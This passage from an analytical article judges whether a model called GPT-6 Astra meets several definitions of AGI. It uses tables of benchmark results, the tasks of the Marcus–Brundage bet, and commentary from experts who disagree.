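| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Scored 57.9% and 74.1% on two programming benchmarks | Not met |
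| Write Pulitzer-quality fiction and non-fiction with little or no help | No published trial | Untested |
| Write an Oscar-quality screenplay with little or no help | No published trial | Untested |
| Make a Nobel-quality, paradigm-shifting discovery with little or no help | Helped improve known results about prime numbers | Not met |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Formalised the Navier–Stokes proof; no trial on the required 20 papers | Untested |

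GPT-6 Astra has not clearly met any of the tasks. This agrees with Marcus's statement in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. But eight of the ten marks are "untested", which does not mean the system failed.

The mark for programming is a judgement call. Neither benchmark requires 10,000 lines of code, though some of their tasks may be harder than writing a long but routine program. But the bet requires the model to succeed "reliably", and a model that gets a quarter or more of its programming tasks wrong doesn't meet that standard. The discovery task is easier to mark, because the work on prime numbers is real progress on an old problem but only improves existing bounds and does not change how mathematicians think about the subject.

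Astra is probably closest on the last task. Ernest Davis, who framed it, and the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed the task and softened it. The system now has to formalise all of 20 papers from different areas, using only results that are already in computer-checked libraries or need little extra reading. A model that formalised the Navier–Stokes proof has a good chance, but an AI may have written that proof in a form that was easy to formalise, whereas human mathematicians often skip steps.

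With two tasks not met, Astra would have to pass all eight of the others to reach the pass mark, including writing a prize-worthy book and a prize-worthy screenplay. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as suited to ordinary adults, two as needing experts, and four as at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would therefore score six, two short of the pass mark. One reader of the bet objected that few people could write such books or make such discoveries, so these tasks come close to superintelligence. The objection seems right. Passing would be very strong evidence of AGI, but failing is weak evidence against it, and weaker still against a claim of partial AGI. It would be better to try the four tasks for ordinary adults first.

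### The verdict for each definition

Huang's unqualified claim that AGI has arrived is the easiest to judge. Under Brockman's description from earlier in the year, an AGI can do almost any intellectual task on a computer. Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench counts against its meeting that description, unless office workers would do equally badly. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and nobody has published such a comparison for Astra. DeepMind's Competent level requires a comparison with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, which nobody has made either. Nor has anyone given Astra the tests proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. ARC Prize, which applies Chollet's definition, tested Astra and said it didn't have the evidence to call the system AGI. Huang's claim is therefore unsupported under all five definitions.

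The verdict on "early or partial AGI" also depends on how the phrase is read, and each reading needs a minimum. If it means a system with some abilities at human level, the system must reach that level in six abilities out of ten when the definition lists ten, and otherwise in at least three that are unlike each other. If it means a system that can do everything some of the time, the system must succeed in at least one attempt out of ten at every kind of task. The six and the one in ten come from the GPT-4 example. The three is new and somewhat arbitrary, but it excludes calculators and chess programs. These minimums were set for Astra after its scores were public, which a careful claimant should avoid, so a suspicious reader should try other numbers.

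| Definition | Some abilities at human level, others missing | Every ability present at a low level | Ancestor of a later AGI | Everything sometimes, but not dependably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost any intellectual task on a computer (Brockman, earlier in 2026) | **Supported:** research mathematics, unfamiliar games, finding security flaws | **Untested:** no trials of everyday tasks such as following a film | **Untested:** no undisputed AGI exists | **Untested:** no repeated trials across all kinds of task |
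| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | **Untested:** no results for whole occupations | **Refuted:** it cannot do manual work | **Untested:** same reason | **Refuted:** it cannot do manual work |
| DeepMind's grid | **Supported:** the same three abilities | **Supported** at the Emerging level: it also learns unfamiliar games | **Untested:** same reason | **Untested:** no comparison with skilled adults on most tasks |
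| Ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | **Untested:** no AGI Score | **Untested:** no test of memory after 48 hours | **Untested:** same reason | **Untested:** no AGI Score |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | **Supported:** it learned dozens of unlike games about as efficiently as people | **Untested:** no trial of skills that take weeks to learn | **Untested:** same reason | **Untested:** trials covered only puzzles and small games |

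Four of the twenty cells support the claim, two refute it and fourteen are untested. A defender of Astra can therefore truthfully call it a partial AGI, meaning that it has reached human level in several different abilities, but this is a modest claim. The two supported cells for DeepMind's grid are especially easy to meet, as DeepMind's own ratings of 2023 chatbots showed. The supported cell for Chollet's definition is stronger evidence, since no leading model could have met it in the spring.

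The two refutations hold only if "work" includes manual jobs. The charter requires most of the valuable work, not all of it, so a supporter could draw up a list of only desk jobs, which would leave both cells untested.

Brockman's remark about looking back belongs in the ancestor column, where every cell is untested and will stay so for some time. He could still make the remark testable by standing by the dates he gave. If no language model can do almost any intellectual task on a computer by the end of 2028, Astra was not the beginning of the AGI era in the sense he described.

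Among the untested cells, the one about memory would be easy to fill and very informative. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes when a job involves more text than it can take in at once, and it can search its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores its memories in its internal numbers or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts to what the user needs. Hendrycks and colleagues would switch such aids off, so testers should run their memory tests on Astra with and without them. If Astra failed even with its notes, it would lack one of the abilities on the list, however well it did at mathematics.

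GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that ARC Prize tested in November, would leave these verdicts unchanged but change the evidence in three cells. Its higher score in ARC Prize's standard harness strengthens the evidence for efficient learning, which was already supported. Its consistency on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* makes it a little more plausible that it can do everything on a computer at least sometimes. Hong's trial at Epoch AI is some evidence against it on whole occupations, but not enough to settle that cell. The supported cells that depend on mathematics and security would also need GPT-6.2's own figures, for the same reason that the Navier–Stokes proof can't count as evidence for Astra.

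### Where the experts disagree

Most of the experts who rejected the label accept the scores, and several of their objections concern particular cells. Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. His prediction that Astra fails at something trivial for an eight-year-old is useful because it can be tested. Finding an intellectual task of this kind that Astra never manages would refute both the claim that it has every ability and the claim that it can do everything sometimes. Walsh should drop the prediction if years of looking turn up no such task.

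Marcus, whose main doubt is about robustness, expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, and to have more trouble with open-ended work. Its scores so far fit this prediction. It scored 97.6% in mathematics and 41.4% in office automation, though nobody has shown that the two tests are equally hard.

Knoop, of ARC Prize, sees invention as the main gap. According to Bauschard, he accepts that Astra can make sense of an unfamiliar environment and pursue goals in it, but sees no evidence that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes. Demis Hassabis has suggested testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. This is a good test of genius but too strict for AGI, because nearly everyone alive would fail it.

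Johnson's objection applies to all the cells. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. She also asks why economic value should define intelligence, when it leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement. Fixing a definition before the tests answers the first complaint but not the second, since someone still has to choose the definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", at most a few weeks before the company's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

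Huxiu goes further, arguing that the disagreement itself shows that Astra is not an AGI, because the dispute would have ended if a system had really crossed the threshold. This would be a good argument if everyone used the same threshold. They don't, so people could go on disagreeing about a system that met four of the five definitions above.

Some experts also think AGI is already here, but they don't all agree with Brockman. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language." On that view, the first AGI came several years before Astra. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, does credit the latest models with reaching AGI, but only the first of four stages. This stage, "competent AGI," only requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. It requires neither the breadth in DeepMind's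 grid nor the autonomy in OpenAI's charter, so a good program for preparing tax returns might qualify.
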